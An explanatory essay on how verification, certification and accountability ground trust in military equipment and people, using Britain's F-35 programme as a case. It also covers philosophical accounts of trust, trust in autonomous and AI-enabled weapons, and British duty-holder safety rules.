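# How accountability, verification and certification ground trust in military systems and the people in them

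## What a military capability system is and the checks it passes through

A military capability system is equipment together with the people, training, procedures, support and command arrangements that let it produce a military effect. A fighter aircraft, for example, is useful only with trained pilots, engineers who can repair it, spare parts, weapons that fit, somewhere to land and a commander with the authority to send it. Armed forces check these things at different times and through different people, and anyone who later depends on the aircraft depends on all of those checks.

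Official definitions in Australia and Britain treat capability as more than equipment. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) defines it as a combination of military equipment, personnel, logistics support, training and other inputs. Its *Defence Capability Manual* (2022) defines capability by its result, as "the power to achieve a desired operational effect in a nominated environment" within a set time and to sustain that effect for a set period. The department lists nine inputs, including major systems, personnel, supplies, facilities and command, and adds that no single input is a capability. Britain's Ministry of Defence also uses nine headings, called Defence Lines of Development: equipment, personnel, training, infrastructure, logistics, organisation, information, doctrine and interoperability (the ability to work with other forces).

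When a capability system lacks some of its elements, its equipment can do less, as Britain's F-35B fleet shows. The F-35B is an American-designed stealth fighter that can take off from a short deck and land vertically. *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, rates it far above any earlier British aircraft. Yet in 2024 the fleet reached only about half the Ministry of Defence's target for the time its aircraft could fly at least one of their seven types of mission, and about a third of the target for being able to fly them all. The main causes were too few British engineers and a worldwide shortage of spares. The ministry had planned on 12 engineers per aircraft without allowing for annual leave, sickness, mandatory training or guard duty.

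The same report shows that between October 2024 and January 2025 the British fleet was ready for at least one mission about three-fifths as often as the worldwide F-35B fleet. In April 2025, as a carrier deployment began and British jets gained priority for spares and maintainers, their readiness rose above the worldwide average. The aircraft's design had not changed in those three months, which suggests that the added support made the difference. The comparison is imperfect because, as the ministry points out, it prepares only the aircraft it has scheduled to fly, which lowers its ordinary figures. But American figures also suggest that readiness depends on support. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reports that US F-35s could fly at least one mission 67 percent of the time in fiscal year 2021 and 44 percent in 2025. Over those years the fleet grew from about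 450 aircraft to more than 800. The office that runs the programme blamed a history of buying aircraft ahead of the depots and parts needed to keep them flying.

### The words for checking

Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that it does what its users need in real use. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, Britain's defence science laboratory, distinguishes them with two questions: did we build the thing right, and did we build the right thing? A system can pass verification and fail validation. The Paveway IV, the main bomb on British F-35s, may meet its full specification, but it lacks the range for a pilot to strike a well-defended target from a safe distance.

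Test and evaluation supplies the data for both, by recording how a system behaves and judging the results against stated criteria. Dstl uses "test" for a pass-or-fail check of one specific function, and "evaluation" for an overall judgement based on many tests and experimental use.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that equipment or a person meets a set standard. The MAWA Forum's *EMAD 1 Acronyms and Definitions Document* (2025), the shared glossary of Europe's military airworthiness authorities, extends the word to organisations, such as a repair firm. Certification differs from testing because it requires authority, so an aircraft with years of good test data stays uncertified until the right body signs. The signature covers only what is in the standard. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, in a draft glossary of June 2026, explicitly excludes survival in a hostile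 environment from its definition of air safety, so an aircraft can hold every safety certificate and still be unsuitable for use against modern air defences.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, and also the work that produces this confidence. It is broader than certification because it draws on all relevant evidence, including test results, certificates, the designers' working methods and years of service records. Engineers set this out in an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. Even a good case does not guarantee that the system will behave acceptably. For military aircraft, the British regulator requires the case to address physical components, procedures and people in combination. Dstl says assessors should try to make the system misbehave, and that if they find no bad news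 at all, they probably have not looked hard enough.

Accountability, by contrast, attaches to a person or body rather than to the machine. It means that someone identifiable must answer for an outcome, give information about it and face the consequences. European military airworthiness rules require each approved organisation to designate an "accountable manager", who answers to the national authority for safety standards and has enough influence to decide how the organisation spends its resources. That influence matters because a manager who cannot hire needed engineers is poorly placed to answer for a shortage of them.

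### One squadron from requirement to retirement

Britain joined the American project that became the F-35 in 1995. In 2001 it committed $2 billion, which gave it a quarter of the voting rights on design and development. Its formal requirement was to be able to use the aircraft at any time or place of its choosing. The ministry turned this into specific demands for a national training centre, a repair hangar, a laboratory for programming mission data and a facility to check that each jet keeps its stealth. Governments and senior officers set such requirements. In Australia a "capability manager", often the chief of a service, is accountable from the detailed requirement through acquisition and use to disposal. Britain gives the F-35 programme a senior responsible owner, though the National Audit Office noted that senior managers usually stay two or three years, in a programme due to run until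 2069.

Next, Lockheed Martin designs the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney the engine, under contracts that a US-led office in Washington manages for all the buyers. Much of the verification happens at this stage, when the companies check parts and software against the specification.

Independent testers then try the aircraft in conditions closer to real use. In 2009 Britain committed to its first three F-35Bs so that they could join operational trials with the American services. Since 2014 the Royal Air Force's 17 Squadron has tested and evaluated the type at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The testers are military crews, who are better placed than the manufacturer to find out whether the aircraft suits the people who will fight in it.

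*Initial and Continued Airworthiness*, guidance from Australia's defence aviation safety regulator, DASA, describes how certification works. The designer gathers evidence, through analysis, tests and other means, that the design meets an agreed list of airworthiness requirements. The authority checks the design against that list and, if satisfied, issues a Military Type Certificate. Britain's Military Aviation Authority uses the same certificate for new aircraft types, including their engines. Britain also requires a Release to Service, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1300* (2014) says must define the configuration in which crews may fly the aircraft and the limits they must observe. Such limits mark out an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which testers have shown that a system performs and its owners allow its use. Another of the Military Aviation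 Authority's regulations requires officials to reduce airworthiness risks to a level accepted by the Operating Duty Holder, the senior officer who answers for the safety of the flying. This gives the person who will carry the risk a say before it arises.

Crews are trained and certified alongside the equipment. Pilots and maintainers of 617 Squadron, Britain's first front-line F-35 unit, began training in South Carolina in 2015, three years before the first jets reached their base at RAF Marham in Norfolk. The British regulator allows aircrew instructors to teach and certify other aircrew, while examiners may only certify them. Aircrew also need regular practice to stay qualified. The ministry originally wanted each F-35 pilot to fly 10 hours a month and later lowered the target to about 7.5. In 2024 the fleet averaged 259 hours a month, too few for all the pilots in post to meet even the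 lower target. Simulators make up part of the difference. The training squadron was also short of instructors, with five full-time in 2025 against a target of 16.

A system enters service through a fielding decision, in which a responsible authority accepts the risk that remains. For example, the ministry declared an initial operating capability for the F-35 in December 2018 with 67 listed exceptions, 20 of which were still open in February 2020. It had planned to reach full operating capability by December 2023, and that year it changed the criteria. The earlier criteria required front-line squadrons with a set number of aircraft and a training squadron at full capacity. The later ones rely on a report about the components of the capability and on the senior responsible owner's military judgement that the force is ready.

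On 17 November 2025 the UK government announced full operating capability for the whole carrier strike group, including its F-35s. The Royal Navy's *UK ‘steps up for European security’ as Carrier Strike Group declared fully* (2025) reports 24 jets aboard HMS Prince of Wales, the most a British carrier of this class had embarked. Four months earlier the auditors had warned that putting two full squadrons to sea would mean borrowing aircraft and engineers from the training squadron, and that fewer aircraft would be available for months afterwards. The declaration may well have been right about what the force could do that autumn, but it is more doubtful that the force could sustain it, which is half of the Australian definition.

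Once the squadron is in use, the checks become daily. After maintenance, an authorised person signs a certificate of release to service to state that the work was done properly. This certificate is separate from the Release to Service, which sets limits for the whole aircraft type. Another signature transfers the aircraft to the crew. The aircraft commander, who is the operator in the most direct sense, is then responsible for flying it safely and completing the mission, while the operational commander decides which missions to order and how much risk to accept. Sometimes the operational commander has little evidence for that decision. For example, stealth coatings wear, but Britain has postponed its own facility for checking them until the 2030s and plans to send two aircraft a year to Italy in the meantime. A commander may therefore have to decide whether to use a jet without knowing if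 it is still hard to detect.

Modifying a system means revisiting questions that its certification had settled. In Britain, a major change to an aircraft requires a reissued type certificate or a separate certificate for the change. The F-35 is undergoing such a change, a new set of processors and software called Technology Refresh 3. Airforce Technology's *Snapshot*, a trade-press analysis, counted 13 of Britain's 47 jets at the new standard in June 2026 and 34 at the old one, with a fully combat-certified version of the new standard not expected before 2027. Britain therefore owns two versions of the F-35, backed by different evidence. Engineers keep track of which is which through configuration control, the routine by which they record, assess, approve and verify every change.

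Britain now plans to retire the F-35 in 2069 instead of 2048. Some of its last pilots have probably not been born yet, and they will rely partly on tests run half a century earlier.

### Automated, learning and agentic systems

Most of these practices were developed for machines that a person directs. An autonomous system chooses among actions in response to its surroundings without a person directing each one. Dstl uses a narrower definition, which requires the system to contain artificial intelligence and to be able to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A ship's defensive gun that tracks and fires at incoming missiles by fixed rules meets the first definition, because no person picks each shot, but under Dstl's definition it is highly automated and not autonomous.

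Automation in this sense follows rules that engineers wrote beforehand, as when an autopilot holds a set altitude. If the autopilot does something odd, an engineer can in principle trace the behaviour through the code to a written requirement and find the mistake.

A learning system gets its behaviour from data. Engineers collect examples, such as thousands of labelled photographs of vehicles, and a training process adjusts the system until its outputs roughly match the labels. Nobody writes down what makes a tank look like a tank. Dstl observes that the training data therefore partly stand in for the requirements, which leaves a verifier with less of a specification to check against. Training can end before the system enters service or continue afterwards. In either case, Dstl advises testing again whenever the data, the algorithm or the computing hardware changes.

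An AI agent takes a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools, for example by searching a database, running code or sending an order to another machine. It then checks the results and revises the plan. An agent asked to get twelve jets ready by Friday might read the maintenance records, find a missing part, request it from another base and rearrange the hangar schedule. Such agents usually have a learned model at their core, so they also have the problem of the missing specification. In addition, they carry out a sequence of actions that no engineer listed in advance, some of them inside systems that belong to other people.

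Learning and autonomy do not have to go together. For example, a program trained to label vehicles in photographs for an analyst takes no action. The analyst and the program still form a human-machine team, so testers must examine their joint performance.

The commander's position is much the same whatever the mixture. A carrier group commander receives a set of certificates, a list of limits, some known gaps and the names of the people who signed, and does not strip the engines, read the flight software or examine the pilots. Depending on the squadron on this basis is a kind of trust, and it is reasonable only if the evidence and safeguards justify the belief that the squadron will perform within stated conditions.

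## Trust, reliance and reasonable expectation

Trust is willingness to depend on something or someone whose behaviour one cannot fully check or control. A commander who sends up a squadron based on its certificates and a pilot who climbs into the cockpit both show trust. People also describe this situation with words such as reliance, confidence and control. The choice of word affects what kind of evidence would make the commander's attitude reasonable.

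### Relying on things and trusting people

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Trusting people means counting on their good will, whereas merely relying on them means counting on their habits, fears or self-interest. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they depended on his routine and not on his concern for them. Baier initially defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Such trust is reasonable only if a person has good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference.

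On this account nobody trusts an ejection seat, because it cannot betray anyone, even if it fails to fire and kills the pilot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that many philosophers would say the same of a chair or the weather, though both can hurt people who depend on them. A technician who skips the seat's inspection, however, can betray the pilot. Baier also treats trusting as entrusting, which means leaving something valuable in another person's care and allowing them some discretion in how to look after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple exceeds that discretion, even if the work was kindly meant, and so does a mechanic who makes an unapproved improvement to a jet.

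The management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reached a similar idea in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Their definition concerns parties with a will of their own, so it too excludes the seat. They also point out that people can cooperate without trust. An employee may work smoothly with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a superior always punishes people who bring bad news, subordinates can predict the punishment and so keep bad news to themselves.

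Mayer and his co-authors take their distinction between confidence and trust from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Someone who leaves home every morning without a weapon, and never considers taking one, has confidence, whereas trust involves seeing a risk, having alternatives and going ahead anyway. By that test, most soldiers aboard a transport aircraft have confidence in it, and many had no alternative because they were ordered aboard. Whether reliance is reasonable is therefore a question mainly for people with a choice, such as the commander who assigns the aircraft and the official who clears it for use.

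Writers on military technology usually extend the word "trust" to machines. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) count positive expectations of a machine's behaviour as trust, whatever one thinks about its motives. They acknowledge a purist objection that trust involves moral intention, which present systems lack. They also cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who holds that nobody needs to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that humans answer for its failures. The definition at the head of this section is also broad. Its drawback is that it leaves out betrayal, which is a large part of what goes wrong when a certificate turns out to be worthless.

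It helps to distinguish reliance from trust and keep both. Crews rely on the aircraft, and they trust the people who designed, checked and cleared it. Krause (2021) similarly writes in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* that trust in a system depends partly on trust in its inventor, its owner and the organisation that issues it.

A reasonable expectation is narrower than trust. It is a belief about how a person or system will perform under stated conditions, justified by the available evidence and safeguards. Lawyers use a related idea, reasonable foreseeability, which also appears in the Canberra principles for autonomous weapons. The defence analyst David Tate would replace talk of trust with claims about assurance. That would be tidier, but soldiers would still have to decide whether to rely on a system, for example when boarding an aircraft.

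### Matching trust to what a machine can do

*Trust in automation* (2004), by the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator's beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and circumstances determine whether the operator acts on that intention. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence of trust, since an operator may trust an automated system but have no time to switch it on, or may use it without trusting it because the alternative is more work.

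They are mainly interested in whether trust matches capability, which they call calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to intervene after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust falls short of what the machine can do, and it can be lethal. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

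Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. If a crew trusts a sensor equally whether it is right 60 or 95 percent of the time, their trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For example, a pilot may sensibly trust an autopilot to hold altitude but distrust it in a crosswind landing.

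By these measures a certificate is rather crude. An aircraft that barely met the standard and one that met it easily receive the same document, so a commander who looks only at the certificate cannot tell them apart. The operating limits and the list of known exceptions are more useful for calibration, because they tie the expectation to particular functions and conditions. A commander who knows that a jet is certified, but not what for, may be no better calibrated than the crew of the Royal Majesty.

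### The argument for relying on what one has not inspected

Armed forces rarely spell out why their members may reasonably depend on equipment and colleagues they have not examined. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. Those who rely on a capability cannot inspect it well enough to judge it for themselves.
2. Institutions check it for them and name people who answer for it.
3. Those checks track how the capability performs.
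4. People who cannot inspect a capability, but have checks of this kind behind it, may reasonably rely on it within the certified conditions.

If all four hold, the commander's reliance on the squadron is reasonable, even if the expectation behind it turns out to be wrong.

The premise requires only that the user's own inspection be insufficient, which is plainly true for a modern aircraft, though the premise is much weaker for a rifle. Users do catch a good many aircraft faults. Pilots walk round the aircraft before every flight, mechanics open its panels, and crews who have flown a type for ten years know things about it that no certifying official does. But a walk-round cannot reveal a flaw in the flight software or a crack inside a turbine disc, and ten years of flying may never include the rare combination of conditions in which the design fails.

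A more cynical reply to the claim about institutions is that they may name people without anyone really answering. Senior managers on Britain's F-35 programme, for example, usually leave their posts decades before the aircraft is due to retire. In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025), a former US Army officer and defence official, warns instead that if lawyers and compliance staff define trustworthy AI, the Pentagon will spend its money on making sure someone can take the blame and not on winning wars. Blaming someone after a crash does not help the crew. A named signatory is valuable mainly beforehand, because someone who expects to answer for a signature has a reason to withhold it. That reason is weaker if the consequences are mild or the official will have moved on before anything breaks, so the claim has to be checked for each institution.

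The argument depends mostly on whether checks track performance, meaning that they would probably have come out differently had the capability been worse. Some checks do not. Plummer mentions radios that passed every laboratory test but overheated in the field, so the laboratory results would have looked just as good whether or not the radios were usable. Defenders of certification can answer that the remedy is better testing in realistic conditions, together with service records that lead the authority to amend or withdraw a certificate when they show that the equipment performs poorly. This is a fair answer for aircraft types with decades of service, but for new equipment it relies partly on records that do not exist yet.

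One may still doubt that certification justifies reliance in war, because an enemy has every reason to push a force out of the conditions in which its equipment works. A certificate gives no support for relying on equipment outside those conditions, and a commander who does so is gambling. Necessity may justify the gamble, but the commander ought to know that the certificate does not. The reliability required also depends on the stakes. A robot that fails once in fifty attempts may be good enough to carry a camera towards a bomb and nowhere near good enough to cut the bomb's wires. Certified conditions must therefore include the purpose as well as the weather and the terrain, and the commander still has to compare the risk with the alternatives.

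### Two imaginary aircraft

A system can be reliable even when its users have no grounds for relying on it. Suppose a workshop builds a flawless aircraft that will never fail in any weather, but no authority has ever examined it. A pilot who flies it on its first day will come home safely, but has no better reason to expect a safe return than a pilot flying the worst aircraft the workshop ever made.

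A pilot who has flown an uncertified aircraft a thousand times without incident has grounds to expect it to fly safely, so certification is not the only basis for a reasonable expectation. Its advantage is that people without that experience can rely on it too. A pilot newly posted to the squadron does not remember those flights and, without certification, has no statement of the conditions they covered and would not know whom to ask about a strange vibration.

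Now suppose officials at a respected authority certify another aircraft without running or reviewing any tests. The pilot has no way of knowing this, because the certificate looks exactly like one backed by tests. The pilot's expectation is still not reasonable in the sense defined above, because the safeguards that should justify it do not exist. Relying on the certificate is an excusable mistake, and the officials are responsible for it.

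Suppose further that this aircraft flies perfectly for thirty years. The officials have still betrayed the pilot in Baier's sense, even though no harm followed, because they accepted the care of the pilot's life and then did not exercise it. If this became known, pilots should start to doubt every aircraft type that authority has certified, including designs with nothing in common. Another country's certificate for the same aircraft, issued after proper tests, would remain as credible as before. The pilots' doubts would depend on who certified an aircraft rather than on its engineering, which is good evidence that they were trusting people all along.

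### Trust and control

Engineers working on military AI usually describe their aim as trust, while diplomats and lawyers discussing the same weapons talk about control. Tim McFarland, in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, points out that international discussions of how to regulate autonomous weapons hardly mention trust. In those discussions, control means measures such as limiting where and for how long a weapon operates and ensuring that a person can switch it off.

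He uses a contractual model of trust from the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues. A person requires the AI to do a particular thing in particular circumstances, such as steering a munition from its origin to its destination. Trust is warranted if the system can fulfil that contract. A type certificate with operating limits is much the same, except that an authority has written down the terms.

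In research on how organisations govern people, McFarland finds two views of how trust and control are related. One view treats them as substitutes, so more of one allows less of the other. For example, a flying school sits an instructor behind a new student, then lets the student fly alone once it trusts them enough. The other view treats them as complements, which strengthen each other or do separate parts of the same job. Air traffic rules are an example, since pilots can trust one another's flying more readily when everyone keeps to assigned heights. McFarland is cautious about applying either view to machines.

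His own proposal is that the law should set limits on an AI system without prescribing how the system stays inside them. Designers would then ensure that operators never need to trust it beyond those limits. This looks sensible and is close to how operating limits already work for aircraft, but it still requires trust. A commander who can switch a weapon off has less need to trust the weapon but more need to trust the people who tested the switch and the radio link that carries the signal. The two views may therefore both be right, one about trust in the weapon and the other about trust in the engineers who built its controls.

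### Trust in what has worked

Many soldiers would say they trust what has worked for them, and that certificates have little to do with it. Plummer proposes a policy based on this view. He argues that trust comes from exercises, deployments and bad conditions, and that the person who must choose in the moment between a new tool and a laminated checklist should define it. He would judge a system, whatever its accreditation, by whether it works when communications are poor, whether it reduces mental effort, whether staff can connect it to other command systems without an engineering degree, and whether it fails gracefully.

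His case is strong wherever official tests do not resemble real use, as with the radios. But personal experience also teaches people to stop watching. Kahn and her co-authors cite a research review which found that people make more errors of over-reliance with automation that is consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A long run of good performance can therefore leave a soldier unprepared for the first failure. People who never use the equipment also have no personal experience on which to base their trust. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an article on the politics of trust in military robotics and AI, counts the public and allied forces among those whose trust a military needs.

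Plummer's remedy is itself institutional. He wants Congress to require a formal operator trust assessment before an AI system enters production, and he wants a senior official with authority to settle disputes between technical, legal and operational ideas of trust. This would add a check in which operators have a say. The disagreement is more about whose evidence institutions should consider than about whether soldiers should trust institutions.

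Surveys give some idea of what officers care about. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran an experiment with senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, the pool from which the United States draws its generals and admirals (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including purpose, precision, autonomy, casualties and regulation, to estimate how much each one affected the rating.

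| Change in the description | Effect on trust (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Precision: from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation: from none to international | +0.09 |
| Autonomy: from shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| Purpose: from strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission: from medium to high | +0.05 |

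Regulation affected trust almost as much as precision did, which suggests that these officers treat outside oversight as a reason to trust. Civilian deaths had about three times the effect of either. Neither the platform nor the list of other countries using the technology had a clear effect. Officers trusted systems under shared control more than fully manual or fully autonomous ones.

In an earlier account of the study, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that nearly 100 officers gave over 800 ratings, and says that this convenience sample does not represent the US military. He describes the officers as sceptical, but most of the averages he gives lie between 0.58 and 0.70, on the trusting side of the midpoint, and only one is below it (0.47, for the highest level of civilian deaths). The descriptions covered air, ground and space systems with purposes such as strikes and intelligence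 collection, so they bear more directly on equipment in the field than on the strategic deliberations that the 2026 article emphasises. The officers reacted to a written list of features and never handled a system, so the study cannot show how their trust would hold up after a month of using one.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke), Lushenko adds that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they do not trust, because military leaders present these as decisive. In the same conversation, the philosopher Adam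 Henschke distinguishes between whether people trust a system and whether it deserves their trust. Surveys record the first, but showing the second takes other evidence.

Kahn and her co-authors come closer to that question, because they measured what people did with advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 invited, tried to identify a military target. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same experiment earlier. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Training may explain this, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. The cadets had also had longer to get used to AI, which may also explain the difference.

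Krause observed in 2021 that there was little evidence on serving troops, and this is still true. US Army weapons researchers have begun to collect it during design. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of over 130 soldiers on the features and limits they would want in autonomous weapons.

### Weapons and plans that nobody can predict

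Some philosophers doubt that soldiers can reasonably trust an autonomous weapon. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish trust based on predictability from a deeper, interpersonal kind based on understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions. In the slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these thin and thick trust. Soldiers need only thin trust in a vehicle, because they know what it will do in familiar conditions. They need thick trust in one another, because they keep facing situations in battle that no training covered, where it helps to know why a comrade acts.

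Roff and Danks argue that an autonomous weapon supports neither thin nor thick trust. If it really adapts to changing conditions, soldiers cannot predict it well enough for thin trust. They cannot have thick trust in it either, because it has no human reasons for them to understand. More autonomy therefore leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. Roff and Danks suggest three changes that might help, perhaps in combination: giving the weapon a specialist handler, as with military dogs; training it together with its unit; and changing how such weapons are developed and bought, so that everyone involved understands them.

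*Trust but Verify* goes further than the distinction supports when it concludes that warfighters currently have no way to trust such a weapon. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in a German journal of military ethics, argues that unreliability should restrict how, when and where forces use these weapons but does not justify a blanket verdict on them. The route of an autonomous mine-hunter in an empty stretch of sea may be unpredictable even though the harm it can do is entirely predictable. Soldiers could then rely on it within those limits and place their thick trust in the people who set them. The objection is stronger where nobody can state the limits in advance, for example when a weapon must tell fighters from civilians in a city where it has never operated. The four-premise argument also fails there, because the weapon is outside the conditions it was certified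 for.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, written for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) accepts reliability as the standard for a model that classifies enemy vehicles, since someone can in principle check whether the object was a tank. He does not extend that standard to generative models, which produce new text such as a plan or an assessment of enemy intent, because a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have none. He calls enemy intent a mystery. He also cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because its users stop paying attention.

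Pfaff proposes replacing reliability with fit, a property of the whole team of people, models and data in a particular environment. Commanders and staffs would ask whether the team represents the situation accurately and intelligibly, whether its explanations are plausible and suited to the context, and whether it revises them when events prove them wrong. They would repeat these questions in every decision cycle and watch for drift.

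If Pfaff is right, the premise about tracking is doubtful for these systems, because testers have no agreed score for the checks to track. He is probably right that a single accuracy figure for a planning model would mislead. But a large part of any plan consists of puzzles with definite answers, such as whether the bridge on the proposed route can carry a tank or whether the fuel will last, and testers can measure how often a model gets these wrong. Judging a model by fit also leaves much of the inspection to its users, who may be tired, hurried and inclined to accept a fluent answer, and Pfaff offers no evidence that staffs can judge fit well under those conditions. He remarks that predators need to catch only enough of the prey they chase to survive. But a predator that misses can usually try again, and a commander cannot promise another chance to soldiers who carry out a bad plan.

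## Accountability: who answers when a system fails

The case for relying on equipment without inspecting it assumes that institutions name people who must provide information about it and face consequences if it fails. Accountability, responsibility, liability and blame can each apply without the others, though people often use the words interchangeably.

Responsibility is the duty to do something properly. *The Officer at Work* (Swain and Pierce, 2017), a chapter of a handbook for American officers, ties it to authority, because nobody can be responsible for what they have no power to do. Liability means that a court can punish someone or order them to pay. Blame is a judgement that someone acted wrongly. Suppose a warship runs onto a reef at night because the officer on watch misread the chart. That officer was responsible for the navigation and is to blame. The captain, asleep below, is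 still accountable and may lose the command, while the state that owns the ship may be liable for the damage to the reef. If the error was in the chart instead, whoever drew it is to blame, but the captain must still explain what happened.

Accountability is a reason to expect good performance, partly because people who think they will have to answer for an outcome have a reason to take care. This works only if they have the time and authority to act on the problems they find, and it does little about errors that nobody notices.

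Accountability also makes people keep records. Officials who expect questions keep the test results and write down why they accepted a known defect, and their successors can read both. These records help investigators trace a failure to a decision, so that someone can change the rule, retrain the crew or replace the person in charge. Harsh penalties give people more reason to take care but also more reason to leave their mistakes out of the record, which makes those mistakes harder to correct.

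### The chain of command

Command is the oldest of these arrangements. In the United States it runs from the President down to the most junior soldier or sailor. As Swain and Pierce describe it, each commander gives subordinates some authority but keeps full responsibility for everything the force does. Delegation therefore makes more people accountable without releasing the commander. It is fair to hold commanders accountable because they also have powers such as inspecting their units and disciplining people.

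The US Navy applies the principle most strictly. Under its regulations, a captain's responsibility is "absolute", and it often relieves captains citing only a loss of confidence in them. Larry Seaquist, a former captain of the battleship Iowa, wrote that the only traditional excuse was an act of God that no prudent commander could have foreseen. The usual justification is that ships operate far from help, where one omission can kill everyone aboard.

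In 1952 the destroyer-minesweeper USS Hobson sank in a collision, killing 176 sailors. The Wall Street Journal, in an editorial on the inquiry, conceded that strict accountability is cruel to well-intentioned people, but argued that "men will not long trust leaders who feel themselves beyond accountability". This seems right about leaders, since a captain who will answer for the engine room has a reason to visit it. But strict accountability is a poor guide to the causes of an accident, and a navy that has replaced the captain may stop looking for whatever else went wrong.

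Officers can object to an order, but the chain of command leaves them limited room to refuse it. During the Second World War, Allied planners proposed to drop the US 82nd Airborne Division on Rome. Its commander, Matthew Ridgway, thought the plan would waste his soldiers' lives and took his objection to the theatre commander, General Harold Alexander. He also suggested sending two officers ahead to see whether the Italians could help. They reported that conditions were bad, and Alexander's headquarters cancelled the drop with the aircraft already on the runway. Ridgway had been prepared to lead the attack if it went ahead.

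### The British duty holder

After the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006, the Ministry of Defence set up a chain of accountability for British military aviation alongside the chain of command. Under the ministry's *RA 1020*, an aviation duty holder is personally and legally accountable for the safe operation and maintenance of particular aircraft. The head of each service is automatically a senior duty holder. Each head appoints named individuals as operating duty holders, who are two-star officers, and delivery duty holders, who usually command air stations. Appointees formally accept the role, and the regulator must endorse them on evidence of their qualifications, including experience of supervising flying.

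Duty holders must keep risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *RA 1210*, a risk is as low as reasonably practicable when reducing it further would take a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. A risk is tolerable if people face it for a defined benefit, it is proportionate to that benefit, and it is adequately controlled. A helicopter gearbox that nobody can make safer without such a sacrifice might therefore pose a tolerable risk on a flight to evacuate the wounded but not on a flight to an air show.

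Ownership of each risk depends on its worst credible outcome and how often that outcome is likely to occur:

| Likelihood | Injury with over a week off normal work | Serious injury | One or two staff deaths | Three or more staff deaths, or one death among the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a year | Operating | Operating | Senior | Senior |
| At least once a year | Delivery | Operating | Operating | Senior |
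| At least once in ten years | Delivery | Delivery | Operating | Operating |
| Unlikely in ten years | Delivery | Delivery | Delivery | Operating |

The table specifies who must decide about a risk, but not whether the risk is tolerable. It also prevents a station commander from quietly accepting, on behalf of the whole air force, a hazard that might kill a crew every year.

A duty holder who cannot show that a risk is tolerable and as low as practicable should stop routine flying. Duty holders should also challenge decisions elsewhere that would undermine safety, such as a cut to a maintenance budget. If their superiors overrule the objection when setting the budget, a named official of at least two-star rank must take responsibility for that decision and record it. Even then, nobody can oblige the duty holder to accept the resulting risk. Duty holders answer through their own chain to the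 Secretary of State for Defence. Commanders in the ordinary chain may not direct them on safety or try to influence them, a protection Ridgway did not have.

An operational commander may override a duty holder's refusal and order crews beyond the limits the duty holder has set, but then takes over the risk and must be ready to justify the order. The ministry regards 72 hours as the longest reasonable period for this, except in the rarest circumstances. A duty holder who disagrees can appeal to the Chief of Joint Operations, and either of them can refer the matter to the Chief of the Defence Staff. Operational commanders are responsible for the danger from enemy fire throughout. The strength of the arrangement is that accountability passes at a known moment, when the commander gives the order, so neither officer can later claim that the other was in charge.

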